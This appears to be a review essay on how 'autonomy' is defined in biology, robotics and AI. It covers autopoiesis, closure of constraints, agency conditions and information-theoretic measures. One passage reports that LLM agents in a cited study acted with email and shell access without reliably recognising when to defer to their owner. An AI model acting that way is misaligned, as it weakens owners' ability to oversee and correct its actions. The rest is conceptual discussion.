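# Autonomy in living and artificial systems: one definition or several facets

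## What it means to call a system autonomous

Autonomy means self-rule. Biologists, engineers, philosophers, doctors and lawyers all use the word, but for very different things. A biologist may call a cell autonomous because it maintains itself by taking in nutrients and rebuilding its own parts. An engineer calls a robot autonomous because nobody is steering it. A hospital patient is autonomous because she decides for herself whether to have an operation.

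A person's self-maintenance can fail while her capacity for self-decision remains intact, and vice versa. A patient on dialysis relies on a machine to keep her blood chemistry within safe limits but may still be able to decide about her treatment. A patient in a coma cannot make decisions, but her cells continue to maintain themselves. The biologist and the doctor may therefore be talking about different properties. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, reviewed the use of the word in artificial life (the study of life through models and machines). They found no accepted definition in that field or in the cognitive sciences, only a common concern with self-governance. The philosopher Margaret Boden, introducing a journal issue on the subject in an article also called *Autonomy*, described the word as a "buzz-word" that had become more popular but no clearer.

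The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law. Greek writers used it mainly as a political term. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), the Greeks called a city-state autonomous when it was entitled to make its own laws and run its affairs without answering to a foreign power. Applied to a person, the word could be a reproach. When the chorus in Sophocles' tragedy calls Antigone *autonomos*, it means that she has put her own judgement above the laws of the city, as Seeskin notes in *Autonomy*. Renaissance and early modern writers revived the political use and, according to *Stoic Autonomy* (2003), extended it to disputes over whether the reformed churches were independent of Rome. In 1762 Jean-Jacques Rousseau described freedom as "obedience to the law one has prescribed for oneself". Immanuel Kant later made self-legislation a feature of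 individual persons, with each rational being setting its own ends under a principle that all other such beings could accept. Much later, in the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela put autonomy at the centre of a theory of living things, and by the early 1990s roboticists were using the word for their machines. Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) sketch a similar history in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, but doubt that anyone can trace clear lines of descent between these uses.

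### A bacterium, a cleaning robot and a software agent

Three systems illustrate the differences. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* lives in the gut of humans and other warm-blooded animals. It can use sugar and a few simple salts to build nearly everything it consists of, including its outer membrane and the enzymes that help to make that membrane. It swims towards food by chemotaxis, in which changes in the concentration of a chemical bias the direction of its movement. It divides when it has grown enough. But it cannot live without a supply of matter and energy from outside. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* explains why living things in general need this supply. They are delicate, so they must avoid or repair damage, and the processes inside them run far from equilibrium and stop without an external source of energy.

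A household cleaning robot detects walls and furniture, steers around them and cleans the floor without supervision. When its battery runs low, it drives back to its charger. It depends on mains electricity, a charger that someone has plugged in, and usually a person who empties the bin and cuts the hair out of the brush. If a wheel breaks, someone has to replace it. The manufacturer chose the robot's job and the battery level at which it stops working and returns to the charger.

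A software agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan and to act with tools over many steps. Given a bug report, a coding agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, without a human approving each step. The agents studied in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, managed files and ran shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) by themselves, but they did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond their competence or when they should defer to their owner. A coding agent also depends on someone to set the task and grant access to the files, on whoever runs the model, and on a data centre's power supply.

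All of these systems depend on something, so dependence alone cannot disqualify a system from being autonomous. For living things, *The Triadic Principle of Biology* proposes sorting dependencies by their specificity. A system is autonomous, in this sense, to the degree that it maintains its organization on inputs of low specificity. The specificity of an input is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of encountering it at a useful concentration in the system's habitat if no other organism were producing it. Water and inorganic ions score low, while a ready-made enzyme scores very high. Read strictly, the rule makes even *E. coli* somewhat less autonomous, since the sugar in a gut is there because other organisms made it. If the rule were extended to robots, which its proponents do not do, a replacement wheel of exactly the right size would presumably score higher than any enzyme.

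### Homeostasis, autopoiesis, agent, facet

Homeostasis means keeping certain variables within limits by counteracting disturbances. A body regulates its temperature this way by sweating in the heat and shivering in the cold, and a thermostat does the same for a room. Moreno and colleagues grant a kind of homeostatic capacity even to a candle flame, which recovers from a small puff of air, but they deny that the flame is autonomous because it only reacts and never acts selectively.

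Maturana coined the word "autopoiesis" from the Greek for "self" and "production". In an autopoietic system, a network of processes makes the components that form the network and its boundary. The standard example is a cell, and the standard contrast is a car factory, which makes cars rather than car factories. In a passage that Froese and colleagues quote, Maturana and Varela connected the idea to homeostasis, writing that the variable an autopoietic system holds constant is its own organization.

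*Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, starts with a description of an agent meant to be uncontroversial, as a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within a specific environment. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook uses a looser definition that covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, including a thermostat. Agency can increase while autonomy decreases, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ties agency to abilities such as changing an environment through tools, and autonomy to how far the designers meant the agent to operate without its user. By these definitions, designers who give a coding agent more tools but make it request approval more often increase its agency and reduce its autonomy.

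A facet is one distinct way in which a system can be autonomous. Possible facets include obtaining energy without help and choosing one's own goals. A field defines a facet for its own purposes and can assess it separately from other facets.

### Facet, level and definition

A facet is a respect in which something is autonomous, and a level is how autonomous it is in that respect. A definition states what makes something autonomous at all. For a cleaning robot, moving around without a driver is a facet, and the amount of clutter it can handle before getting stuck might determine its level. Testing the robot on cluttered floors can't show whether moving around without a driver is enough to make it autonomous, because that depends on the definition.

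Boden (1993) argues in *Autonomy and Artificiality* that autonomy "is not an all-or-nothing property". On her account, it depends on three aspects of how behaviour is controlled, each a matter of degree: how far inner mechanisms shaped by the system's history come between the environment and the response, how far the system generated those mechanisms itself instead of having them imposed from outside, and how far it can reflect on or modify them. A cleaning robot that stores a map of the flat has a little of the first kind of autonomy and almost none of the second, since engineers wrote the mapping program.

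Froese and colleagues draw the broadest division, between behavioural and constitutive autonomy. Behavioural autonomy is stable and flexible action in an environment without continuous outside direction, regardless of who made the system. Constitutive autonomy is a system's production and maintenance of itself as a distinct unit. Behavioural autonomy clearly comes in degrees, but constitutive autonomy may not. Varela held that "either a system is an autopoietic system or it is not", although other theorists in the same tradition have tried to grade it.

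A level of autonomy means little unless one knows which facet it measures, and two scales can rate the same change differently without contradicting each other. *Agents of Chaos* uses Mirsky's six-step scale, on which an agent at level 2 executes well-defined sub-tasks, while an agent at level 3 also recognises when a situation is beyond it and hands control to a human. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent to stop and ask for help when it cannot handle a problem. The agent may have gone up a level on Mirsky's scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* measures how far an agent operates without its user, so on that scale the agent has probably gone down, because it now involves its user more often.

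Autonomy can also be confused with capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, separates an agent's autonomy (its independence from user involvement) from its capability (how well it performs on benchmarks), but reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A coding agent that fixes harder bugs than last year's model is more capable, but whether it is also more autonomous depends on how much its user still has to do.

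### Three answers

One answer takes the definition from life. Moreno and colleagues call autonomy the main feature of life, and *A Matter of Time* (2026) defines it as "closure to efficient causation under material openness". This means that matter and energy flow through the system, but the system itself produces the things inside it that make its processes happen. The cleaning robot fails this test, unlike *E. coli*, because cleaning floors does nothing to produce the robot. This definition has the advantage of explaining the "self" in self-rule. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a robot usually counts as one unit because its parts are mechanically connected and an observer finds it useful to treat them as one. But the observer must be a unit too, and if that takes another observer, the explanation never ends. A cell avoids this problem because it marks itself off from its surroundings.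 Froese and colleagues object that the definition excludes most of what artificial-life researchers build. It may not always exclude software, however. *OpenLife* (2026) starts work on language-model agents from a life-based definition, on which an agent acts so as to contribute to its own continued existence.

A rival approach looks for one measure that applies to every system, living or not. Bertschinger and colleagues, in *Autonomy* (2008), tentatively proposed measuring how much information a system's present state gives about its next state, beyond what the history of the environment already provides. If the present state adds nothing, either the environment or chance determines what the system does, so the system does not control its own behaviour. A measure of this kind would let researchers compare a bacterium with a robot without first deciding which of them is alive, but they would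 still have to choose which measure to use. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, found no consensus on a rigorous, measurable definition, and compared a range of candidates on small artificial agents that had evolved to solve a navigation task.

The remaining answer is that autonomy has several facets, which need not be merged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports that some philosophers of human autonomy think the word refers to different things in different contexts, while others keep a single overarching concept and split it into separable dimensions. Joel Feinberg found at least four meanings within moral and political philosophy alone. Collins, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomy*, argue that a robotic team member can be autonomous in a weakened sense with a "family resemblance"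 to human autonomy, meaning that the cases overlap in various ways without having to share one defining feature. Someone who takes this view would describe a system by an autonomy profile, facet by facet, and would not add the results into one score.

### What one kind of autonomy is evidence for

Whether autonomy is one property or several facets affects what people may infer from a system's behaviour. Suppose a cleaning robot runs low on power, leaves the carpet half done and docks. If autonomy is a single property, an observer might take this as evidence that the robot maintains itself in something like the way a bacterium does. If autonomy is several facets, the behaviour is evidence only of the facet observed, and anyone who wants to infer the others needs a reason to think that the facets occur together in systems of that sort.

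In organisms, one facet of autonomy can be evidence of another. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes autonomy as intrinsic to living things and visible in how they sense, move, learn, manage energy and set goals. Every cell known to swim up a sugar gradient also builds its own membrane, so the swimming is good evidence of the building. In a machine, a designer can install one facet without the other. A rule that sends a robot to its charger at 15% battery produces docking whether or not the robot maintains itself in any deeper sense, so the docking is almost no evidence that it does.

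*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws a similar distinction about goals. It calls autonomy weak when an agent chooses the means to goals that others have given it, and strong when the agent can define its own goals and values. A coding agent that chooses which files to edit shows plenty of weak autonomy. This is little evidence of strong autonomy, and it falls far short of showing that the agent, like the patient, has a claim to have its decisions respected. Inferences from a missing feature can also fail. A security team cannot predict what a coding agent will do with shell access from its lack of a metabolism.

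A defender of the life-based definition can reply that the facets are less separable than this suggests. Perhaps nothing has goals of its own unless it also has to keep itself in existence. In that case, a system's lack of self-production would be evidence that it has no goals of its own, because it would have no intrinsic norm, meaning a standard of success or failure that arises from its own organization and not from a designer or user. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) reports that researchers disagree on this question. Some tie autonomy to metabolism and so doubt that current machines have it. Others allow synthetic forms of self-maintenance, or define autonomy through closed loops of sensing and acting. The disagreement is more than verbal, because it depends on whether and how self-production generates norms.

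## One definition from biology: autonomy as self-production

Anyone who reserves autonomy for living things has to explain why self-production matters so much. The best argument is that a cell's own activity makes it a single thing, whether or not anyone observes it. The parts of a dismantled computer do not disintegrate, as Montévil and Mossio (2015) point out in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. But once a cell stops producing itself, its parts gradually diffuse into "a homogeneous molecular soup", as Varela wrote in *The Creative Circle*.

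A cleaning robot's unity, by contrast, depends on an observer. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, described a living thing's identity as "owned by, not loaned to its subject". If a robot's identity depends on an observer, so does its autonomy. Maturana and Varela drew that conclusion in texts that Whitaker (2003) collects in *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*. They called a system allopoietic if it produces something other than itself, and denied that such a system is autonomous, because the changes it undergoes serve that production.

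### Autopoiesis, clause by clause

The full definition, in the 1979 wording that Whitaker reproduces, describes a network of processes that produces components. These components must continuously regenerate the network that produced them, and they must make it a concrete unity by specifying where in space it exists.

In *E. coli*, the network is metabolism, the chemical reactions that make amino acids, lipids and the cell's other materials. The components include enzymes, ribosomes (which assemble proteins) and the membrane. Enzymes regenerate the network by speeding up its reactions, including those that supply amino acids for new enzymes. Lipids make the network a unity by assembling into a membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

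The membrane in turn makes metabolism possible. It keeps enzymes and their raw materials close enough together to meet and react often, and its pumps and channels control what enters and leaves. It also keeps the concentration of protons different on its two sides, and the cell uses that difference to make much of its ATP, the molecule that carries energy to other reactions. If the membrane bursts, the reactions gradually stop, and without them the cell can't repair the membrane.

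The definition does not mention reproduction. A cell that never divides is still autopoietic as long as it keeps remaking itself.

### Why Varela separated autonomy from autopoiesis

Varela came to think that autopoiesis was too specific to cells to define autonomy in general. It requires a system to produce its components and a boundary in something like physical space. Animal societies and human institutions also seemed autonomous to him, but an institution has no membrane and does not produce its members. The nervous system raises a similar problem. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maturana had inferred from experiments on vision that neural activity forms a closed system. Yet neurons change one another's activity without producing one another.

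In *Principles of biological autonomy*, first published in 1979 and reissued in 2025, Varela treated autopoiesis as one kind of autonomy. He proposed that every autonomous system is organizationally closed. This means that its processes depend recursively on each other for their own generation, and together they make the system a recognizable unity in whatever domain they occur. An autopoietic system meets this condition by producing its own physical components, but other autonomous systems may meet it in other ways.

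"Closed" here means circular, not sealed off, since matter and energy still pass through. But circularity is common in nature. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and seawater evaporates into clouds that bring rain. Montévil and Mossio object that autopoietic theory never specified precisely enough what is closed in a living system, and so left it unclear how a cell differs in principle from such a cycle.

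### Closure of constraints

Their solution is to distinguish processes from constraints. A process is a change in which something gets used up or turned into something else. A constraint affects how a process goes but comes out of it unchanged.

In a process where *A* becomes *B*, *C* is a constraint at a timescale τ if and only if, at τ, (1) *B* turns out differently depending on whether *C* acts on the process, and (2) the aspects of *C* that make the difference stay the same while the process runs.

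Lactase, an enzyme that splits milk sugar, meets both conditions. Without it, the reaction would be far too slow to be useful to a cell. The enzyme changes briefly when it binds the sugar but returns to its original state by the end of the reaction. Over longer periods it decays, so lactase is a constraint on this reaction at this timescale. Whether anything is a constraint depends on the process and the timescale. The sugar is not a constraint here, because the reaction consumes it. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, whose work Montévil and Mossio build on, would have called the sugar a material cause and the enzyme an efficient cause.

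Constraints wear out, so something has to make new ones. One constraint, *C*₁, depends on another, *C*₂, if *C*₂ constrains a process that produces the features *C*₁ needs for its work. An enzyme depends in this way on the ribosome that assembles it and on the messenger RNA that carries its sequence. The dependence is direct if no later process at the same timescale contributes to the feature in question. A set of constraints is then closed when:

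1. each member depends directly on at least one other member;
2. each member has at least one other member that depends on it; and
3. the set does not split into two closed sets.

An enzyme that carries out the last step in making a membrane lipid constrains the lipid's production, so the membrane depends on the enzyme. The enzyme also depends on the membrane, because it is a protein and the membrane constrains protein synthesis. Without the membrane, ribosomes and amino acids would drift apart, and the membrane stays much the same while a ribosome makes one protein. The two form a loop, but Montévil and Mossio would not call the pair a system. They ascribe closure only to the largest known set of mutually dependent constraints, which here is at least the whole cell. If the cell is a bacterium in the gut, the gut wall also constrains it by channelling food towards it, but the wall is not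 part of the system because the bacterium does not make it.

The loop also has to span different timescales. The enzyme acts in a fraction of a second but takes much longer to make. The membrane has to stay stable for much longer than any single step in building it takes. Montévil and Mossio argue that every closed system needs both kinds of constraint, some that take longer to make than to act and some that take less time.

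The water cycle fails the test. Clouds, rivers and seas turn into one another, but none of them stays unchanged while constraining how another forms. The constraints come from the ground and the sun, which the cycle does not produce.

A candle flame comes closer to meeting the definition. Burning wax heats the air, which rises and draws in fresh oxygen. The burning thus maintains a current that plausibly counts as a constraint, because it affects the burning and its overall pattern persists while each bit of wax burns. But the definition requires each constraint to depend on another constraint in the set. The wick also shapes the burning, though the flame only destroys it. The flame therefore seems to maintain only one constraint, whereas *E. coli* has thousands that maintain one another. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) accordingly places closure at the transition "from a flame to a cell".

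Whether a candle flame is excluded depends on what one counts as a constraint. Someone could count the hot zone that vaporizes the wax as a second constraint and claim that the two form a closed pair. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) judge closure outside biology highly unlikely, but they say it is controversial whether self-organizing systems sustained by a flow of energy achieve some simpler form of self-determination.

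### Adaptivity and the three conditions for agency

A closed system need not act to prevent its own breakdown. One can imagine a cell that makes all its own parts, tolerates small disturbances and bursts at the first large one. A falling sugar supply would make no difference to such a cell until it was fatal. Di Paolo (2005) therefore added adaptivity in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. An adaptive system regulates its own states and its relation to its surroundings according to whether it is moving towards or away from its viability limits, and it can reverse a dangerous trend before reaching them. *E. coli* does something like this when it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, and so tends to keep swimming towards food.

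Di Paolo then helped Barandiaran and colleagues build adaptivity into a definition of agency with three necessary conditions. One of them, individuality, requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by regenerating itself and its membrane. A gas in a bottle fails this condition because the bottle separates it from its surroundings. A language model also fails because it does not produce itself.

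Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues define this in terms of modulation. Let *S* be the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment. Each changes as a function of both, so to that extent the relation is symmetrical. But the agent can also, for a limited time, change some of the conditions *p* under which the two interact, so that Δ*p* = *H*(*S*). When a diver jumps off a cliff, for example, the diver's muscles change these conditions by replacing solid ground with free fall. The environment does not typically do the same. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird is still acting when the wind does most of the work. Statistical influence can't be the test either, because a diver and someone who falls off the same cliff have nearly the same physical interaction with the air on the way down.

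Normativity requires that the system regulate the interaction by a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, so they satisfy individuality and asymmetry, but they are not actions because she does not regulate them by any norm. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth satisfies a norm set by the kitten's body, but asymmetry is missing because the mother is acting, not the kitten. A bacterium that uses its metabolism to guide its movement satisfies all three conditions.

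Real *E. coli* fits less neatly, because much of its steering depends on receptors that respond to a chemical whether or not the cell can use it, and it will swim towards some substances that it cannot digest. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem regulating by a fixed norm, independently of the agent's current state and organization, acts on the agent as an external constraint. Yet Barandiaran and Moreno hold that adaptivity needs a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest of a globally integrated system. The two positions are compatible only if the decoupling is limited, and nobody has said how limited it must be. The question also matters for machines, since engineers build regulatory subsystems that follow fixed norms.

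### Does a norm follow from precarious existence?

The argument for intrinsic norms starts from the precariousness of living systems, whose parts decay and whose reactions run down unless the system keeps renewing them. A living system therefore has viability limits, which its own organization fixes without a designer or observer. Hence some conditions are good for it and others bad, and it ought to do certain things to continue existing. Jonas, writing about metabolism, said that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

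Everything before "hence" is true of a bacterium and can be tested by experiment. But the last step, from what keeps a system going to what it ought to do, does not follow from precariousness alone. A candle flame is precarious too. It goes out if oxygen falls below a limit set by the chemistry of burning wax, not by an observer. Yet few people would say that a flame ought to stay lit, or that it has failed at something when it goes out.

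Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define functions as causal relations subject to closure. A membrane pump, for example, helps maintain the cell that maintains it. A leaking pump is therefore failing at its function, even if no one designed it. Their account explains well how a part can malfunction, but it measures the part by its contribution to the whole and leaves open why the survival of the whole should count as success.

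Adaptivity helps with this, because an adaptive cell responds differently to getting safer and getting closer to death. The distinction affects what the cell does and is not just a biologist's way of sorting outcomes. A thermostat also responds differently to different temperatures, but a defender can reply that it will go on existing if the room gets cold. A bacterium's existence depends on the variables it regulates, so what it does can preserve or destroy the organization that sets the standard.

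This seems enough for an intrinsic norm in a modest sense. It explains why swimming towards an indigestible chemical is a mistake by the bacterium's standard and not merely by ours, but it does not show that anything matters to the bacterium. Barrett argues that Weber and Varela's influential paper on biological purpose has this ambiguity, because it leaves unclear whether they go beyond a purely proscriptive framework, which only rules out what would destroy the system. On Barrett's reading, adaptivity and agency clarify the link between self-production and making sense of the world, but do not settle what value is.

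The content of the norm is also a problem, because self-maintenance explains much of what organisms are organized to do, but apparently not all of it. Some strains of *E. coli* respond to a viral infection by shutting down or dying before the virus can multiply, which protects neighbouring cells, often close relatives. The cell has specialized machinery for this response, and an evolutionary biologist would call it a success, yet it counts as a failure if the only norm is to continue existing. One could assign the norm to the colony instead, but would then have to show that the colony is itself a closed system.

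### A threshold, with degrees above it

Like Varela, Montévil and Mossio treat closure as all-or-nothing, because a loop of dependence either exists or doesn't. But nobody has a complete map of the constraints in any organism, so every judgment about closure relies on a partial description. Cooperation between organisms makes the boundary even harder to draw. Suppose some members of a human group hunt, others cook, and each needs the other to survive. The group might then seem to be the closed system, and the individuals only parts of it. Montévil and Mossio answer that the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect, because other processes come between the hunt and the maintenance of anyone's body. On their account, the group satisfies the first two clauses of the definition but still splits into separate closed systems.

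Autonomy can still come in degrees once a system is over the threshold. Two closed cells can differ in how many of their working parts they make and in how wide a range of threats they can counteract. Barandiaran and colleagues likewise allow normativity to be stronger or weaker. Whether a system is autonomous then depends on closure, and how autonomous it is depends on its adaptivity or self-sufficiency.

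### Purposes, habits and the break with the original theory

The account of norms comes mostly from enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the self-maintaining activity of organisms in their surroundings. They adopted the concept of autopoiesis from Maturana and Varela, but the original theory did not allow for intrinsic purposes. Whitaker explains that an observer can ascribe a purpose to an allopoietic machine based on its role in a larger system, but not to an autopoietic machine as such.

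Villalobos and Ward, in *Living systems*, argue that this leaves enactivism with an internal tension. In their view, autopoietic theory is consistent. It holds that a closed system's own structure determines how it changes, and that aims are only part of an observer's description. Enactivists keep the closure but also describe living beings as directed at their environment, so that a bacterium treats sugar as food. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) partly concede that enactivism has moved away from the original framework, describing the newer ideas as "extensions—perhaps even departures". Departing from a theory isn't a fault, and one of the additions, adaptivity, is meant to supply the missing link to the environment. But enactivists can't cite autopoiesis alone as the source of intrinsic norms and need the additions to account for them.

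Another departure makes the definition less dependent on metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues call life sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the interdependent processes in their definition may be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, lists sensorimotor autonomy separately from basic autonomy. The distinction may be useful because a pattern of behaviour can sustain itself while damaging the body that makes it possible. In smoking, for example, each cigarette strengthens the craving and the routines that lead to the next one, and the habit fades if the smoker stops for long enough.

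If such habits count as autonomous, one person contains several autonomous organizations whose norms can conflict. The definition still has a single form, a precarious network whose processes sustain one another, but it no longer applies only to living things. A robot without a metabolism could in principle qualify through its habits. Anyone who liked the biological definition for drawing a firm line between organisms and machines would lose that reason to prefer it.

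### Many closures

Even the central term, closure, has no settled meaning. Rubin and colleagues list eight notions related to organizational closure. For the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, a system is open to energy but closed to information and control. Jean Piaget's cyclic closure is the circular organization that persists while matter flows through an open system. In Maturana and Varela's operational closure, a network's operations produce further operations of the same network. Rosen's closure to efficient causation requires a system to produce its own efficient causes, and metabolic closure develops a similar idea for metabolism. In Howard Pattee's semantic closure, genes specify the proteins that read genes. In Stuart Kauffman's catalytic closure, the molecules in a set catalyse one another's formation. Closure of constraints is the most recent notion on the list.

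Chemists who study reaction networks use the word in another way. In *chemical organization theory*, as *A Structural Theory of Admissible Transitions in Biological Reaction Networks* (2026) presents it, a set of chemical species is closed if no reaction among its members produces anything outside the set. It is self-maintaining if the reactions can run at rates that leave no member in net decline. A jar of helium meets both conditions because nothing in it reacts, but it is clearly not autonomous.

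Rubin and colleagues propose to understand organizational closure as "a circular organization of efficient causes" through which living beings produce and maintain the conditions of their own existence. They do not choose among the competing accounts of closure. They also argue that no algorithm can fully capture it, which bears on computer models of life. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) gives some formal support for a common core. It observes that autopoiesis, Rosen's closure and closure of constraints all take the form of a fixed-point condition. Roughly, this means that the organization produces itself.

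The proposal works well for distinguishing a cell from a thermostat or a water cycle, but less well for unifying everything on the list. Ashby's closure concerns information and control, and Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, call autopoietic theory radically incompatible with his approach. Tying closure to living beings also excludes the societies and institutions that Varela widened the definition to include. A fixed point describes what stays the same, whereas *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* stresses that living things have histories in which the range of possible forms changes.

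Biologists widely share the idea that a living system's parts keep one another in existence, but several definitions make it precise in different ways. The choice of definition hardly matters for *E. coli*, but it does for *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of aphids. *Buchnera* has lost the genes for making its membrane phospholipids and apparently gets these lipids from its host. It can still pass Montévil and Mossio's test, which requires only that each constraint depend directly on some other constraint in the set, because it makes proteins that help to maintain the membrane. *Life as Plasmas* states Rosen's criterion as a requirement that a living organism synthesize every efficient cause it needs, and *Buchnera* fails it. A person may fail as well, because two human enzymes cannot work without vitamin B12, which only microbes can make.

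## One measure for every system: autonomy as a quantity of information

Applying closure of constraints to a new system requires knowing which of its parts make or maintain which others. The rival approach, one measure for every system, does not need that knowledge because it ignores what a system consists of. Bertschinger and colleagues were surprised that so few such measures existed for a concept that many disciplines treat as basic. In an earlier version of their 2008 paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues thought the discussion led towards autonomy as a defining concept of life. The biologists share that ambition, but a measure of information has no term for metabolism, membranes or repair.

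### Two measures of self-determination

The mathematics comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about a variable *X*, in bits:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. *H*(*X*∣*Y*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains, on average, for someone who knows *Y*. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*∣*Y*) is how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X* on average.

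Let *S* be the system's present state, *E* the environment's state and *S*′ the system's next state. Bertschinger and colleagues use two measures of autonomy. The unconditional one, *I*(*S*′;*S*), is how well the system's present state predicts its next. The conditional one, *I*(*S*′;*S*∣*E*), is how much the present state adds for someone who already knows the environment. (In the full version, *E* covers the environment's history as well as its present state.)

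The conditional measure is a difference between two uncertainties:

*I*(*S*′;*S*∣*E*) = *H*(*S*′∣*E*) − *H*(*S*′∣*S*,*E*)

The term *H*(*S*′∣*E*) is called non-heteronomy ("heteronomy" comes from the Greek for rule by another). If this term is zero, the environment fixes what the system does next. A system can also escape the environment's control by behaving at random, so the measure subtracts *H*(*S*′∣*S*,*E*) to remove chance and leave self-determination. Suppose a robot turns left or right on the toss of a fair coin. Its non-heteronomy is 1 bit, because the surroundings don't help predict the turn. The robot's present state doesn't help either, so *H*(*S*′∣*S*,*E*) is also 1 bit and the difference is zero.

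### Four one-bit systems

The two measures can give conflicting results even when the system and the environment have only one bit each. In the cases below, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| System | Rule | *I*(*S*′;*S*) | *I*(*S*′;*S*∣*E*) | *H*(*S*′∣*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | *S*′ copies *E*, which is independent of *S* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory cell | *S*′ = *S*, and *E* is independent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
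| Toggle lamp | *S*′ = *S* XOR *E*, and *E* is independent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matched pair | *S*′ = *S*, and *E* always equals *S* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The follower and the memory cell are easy cases, and the measures agree about them. The lamp has a push-button: a press (*E* = 1) flips it, and no press leaves it as it was. If presses come half the time, neither the lamp's current state nor the button's helps to predict whether the lamp will be on next, but knowing both is enough to predict it with certainty. In the matched pair, either variable is enough by itself, so the system's state adds nothing once the environment is known.

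Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, trace the disagreement to two ways of dividing up the same total:

*I*(*S*′;*S*,*E*) = *I*(*S*′;*S*) + *I*(*S*′;*E*∣*S*) = *I*(*S*′;*E*) + *I*(*S*′;*S*∣*E*)

The left side is the total information that the system and the environment together provide about the next state, which is 1 bit in all four cases. One way to split this total is to count what the system's state predicts alone and assign the remainder to the environment. The other is to count what the environment predicts alone and assign the remainder to the system. The whole bit goes to whichever is counted first in the matched pair, but to whichever is counted second in the lamp.

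A newer technique, partial information decomposition, sorts the total into information that only the system provides, information that only the environment provides, redundant information (available from either) and synergistic information (available only from both together). Both measures include the information that only the system provides, but the unconditional measure adds the redundant part and the conditional measure adds the synergistic part. Krakauer and colleagues expect a decomposition to resolve the ambiguity, but after separating the parts, someone still has to decide whether the lamp or the finger on the button deserves credit for the synergistic information. Krakauer and colleagues also seem to confuse redundancy with synergy. They take a large positive difference *I*(*S*′;*S*) − *I*(*S*′;*S*∣*E*) as a sign of complex synergy between an individual and its environment, but in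 their own example of synergy, XOR, the difference is −1.

Bertschinger and colleagues recommend the conditional measure when the system can't influence its environment and there is no synergy, and the unconditional measure when the system fully controls its environment. Many systems fit neither description. Suppose a coding agent copies its plan into a notes file, and an observer counts the file as part of the environment. The plan and the file always match, so the conditional measure is zero, even though the agent wrote the file. Both measures would have the same values if the user had written the file and the agent had taken its plan from it.

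### What a memory cell gets right

An isolated memory cell scores as high as any one-bit system can. This is not a quirk of the example, since Bertschinger's 2009 research summary reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems. A chip with a million bits that nobody touches would score a million, if one compares many such chips with random contents. (A single chip whose contents never change shows no variation and scores zero.)

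A variable that a body holds perfectly steady through homeostasis contributes nothing to this measure, because it has no entropy and *I*(*S*′;*S*) can't exceed *H*(*S*′). The body's other variables, including those that do the regulating, may still contribute plenty. But the measure can't by itself capture what biologists mean by autonomy if an untouched chip's contents add to its score and a body's steady temperature adds nothing directly.

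Krakauer and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that an individual also needs some robustness or capacity for correcting errors, and that this self-preserving quality usefully separates biological from physical phenomena. But their formulas don't include that requirement. Kolchinsky and Wolpert build something like it into the measure in a 2018 proposal, which *Hybrid Life* (2022) summarizes. They scramble the correlations between a system and its environment and count only the information whose loss makes the system worse at maintaining itself. The untouched chip should then score close to zero, since its contents don't help it stay in existence. However, the measure is no longer neutral between theories, because it relies on the biological idea that continued existence is what counts.

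### Who draws the boundary

Both measures require someone to decide first what belongs to *S* and what belongs to *E*, a distinction that Bertschinger and colleagues call "seemingly innocent". They tried their measures on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders in the Game of Life, and a 1974 computer model of a self-repairing boundary.

Gliders show why the distinction is hard to draw. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that travels diagonally across the grid. It eventually leaves behind all the squares it started on, so no fixed list of squares can serve as *S*. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) concludes that fixed sets of variables are the wrong starting point. He looks instead for patterns across space and time in which every part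 makes every other part more probable. Organisms should meet this criterion, because half an organism is much rarer than a whole one. Biehl says that soap bubbles meet it too, and he offers it as a definition of an entity, not of an agent.

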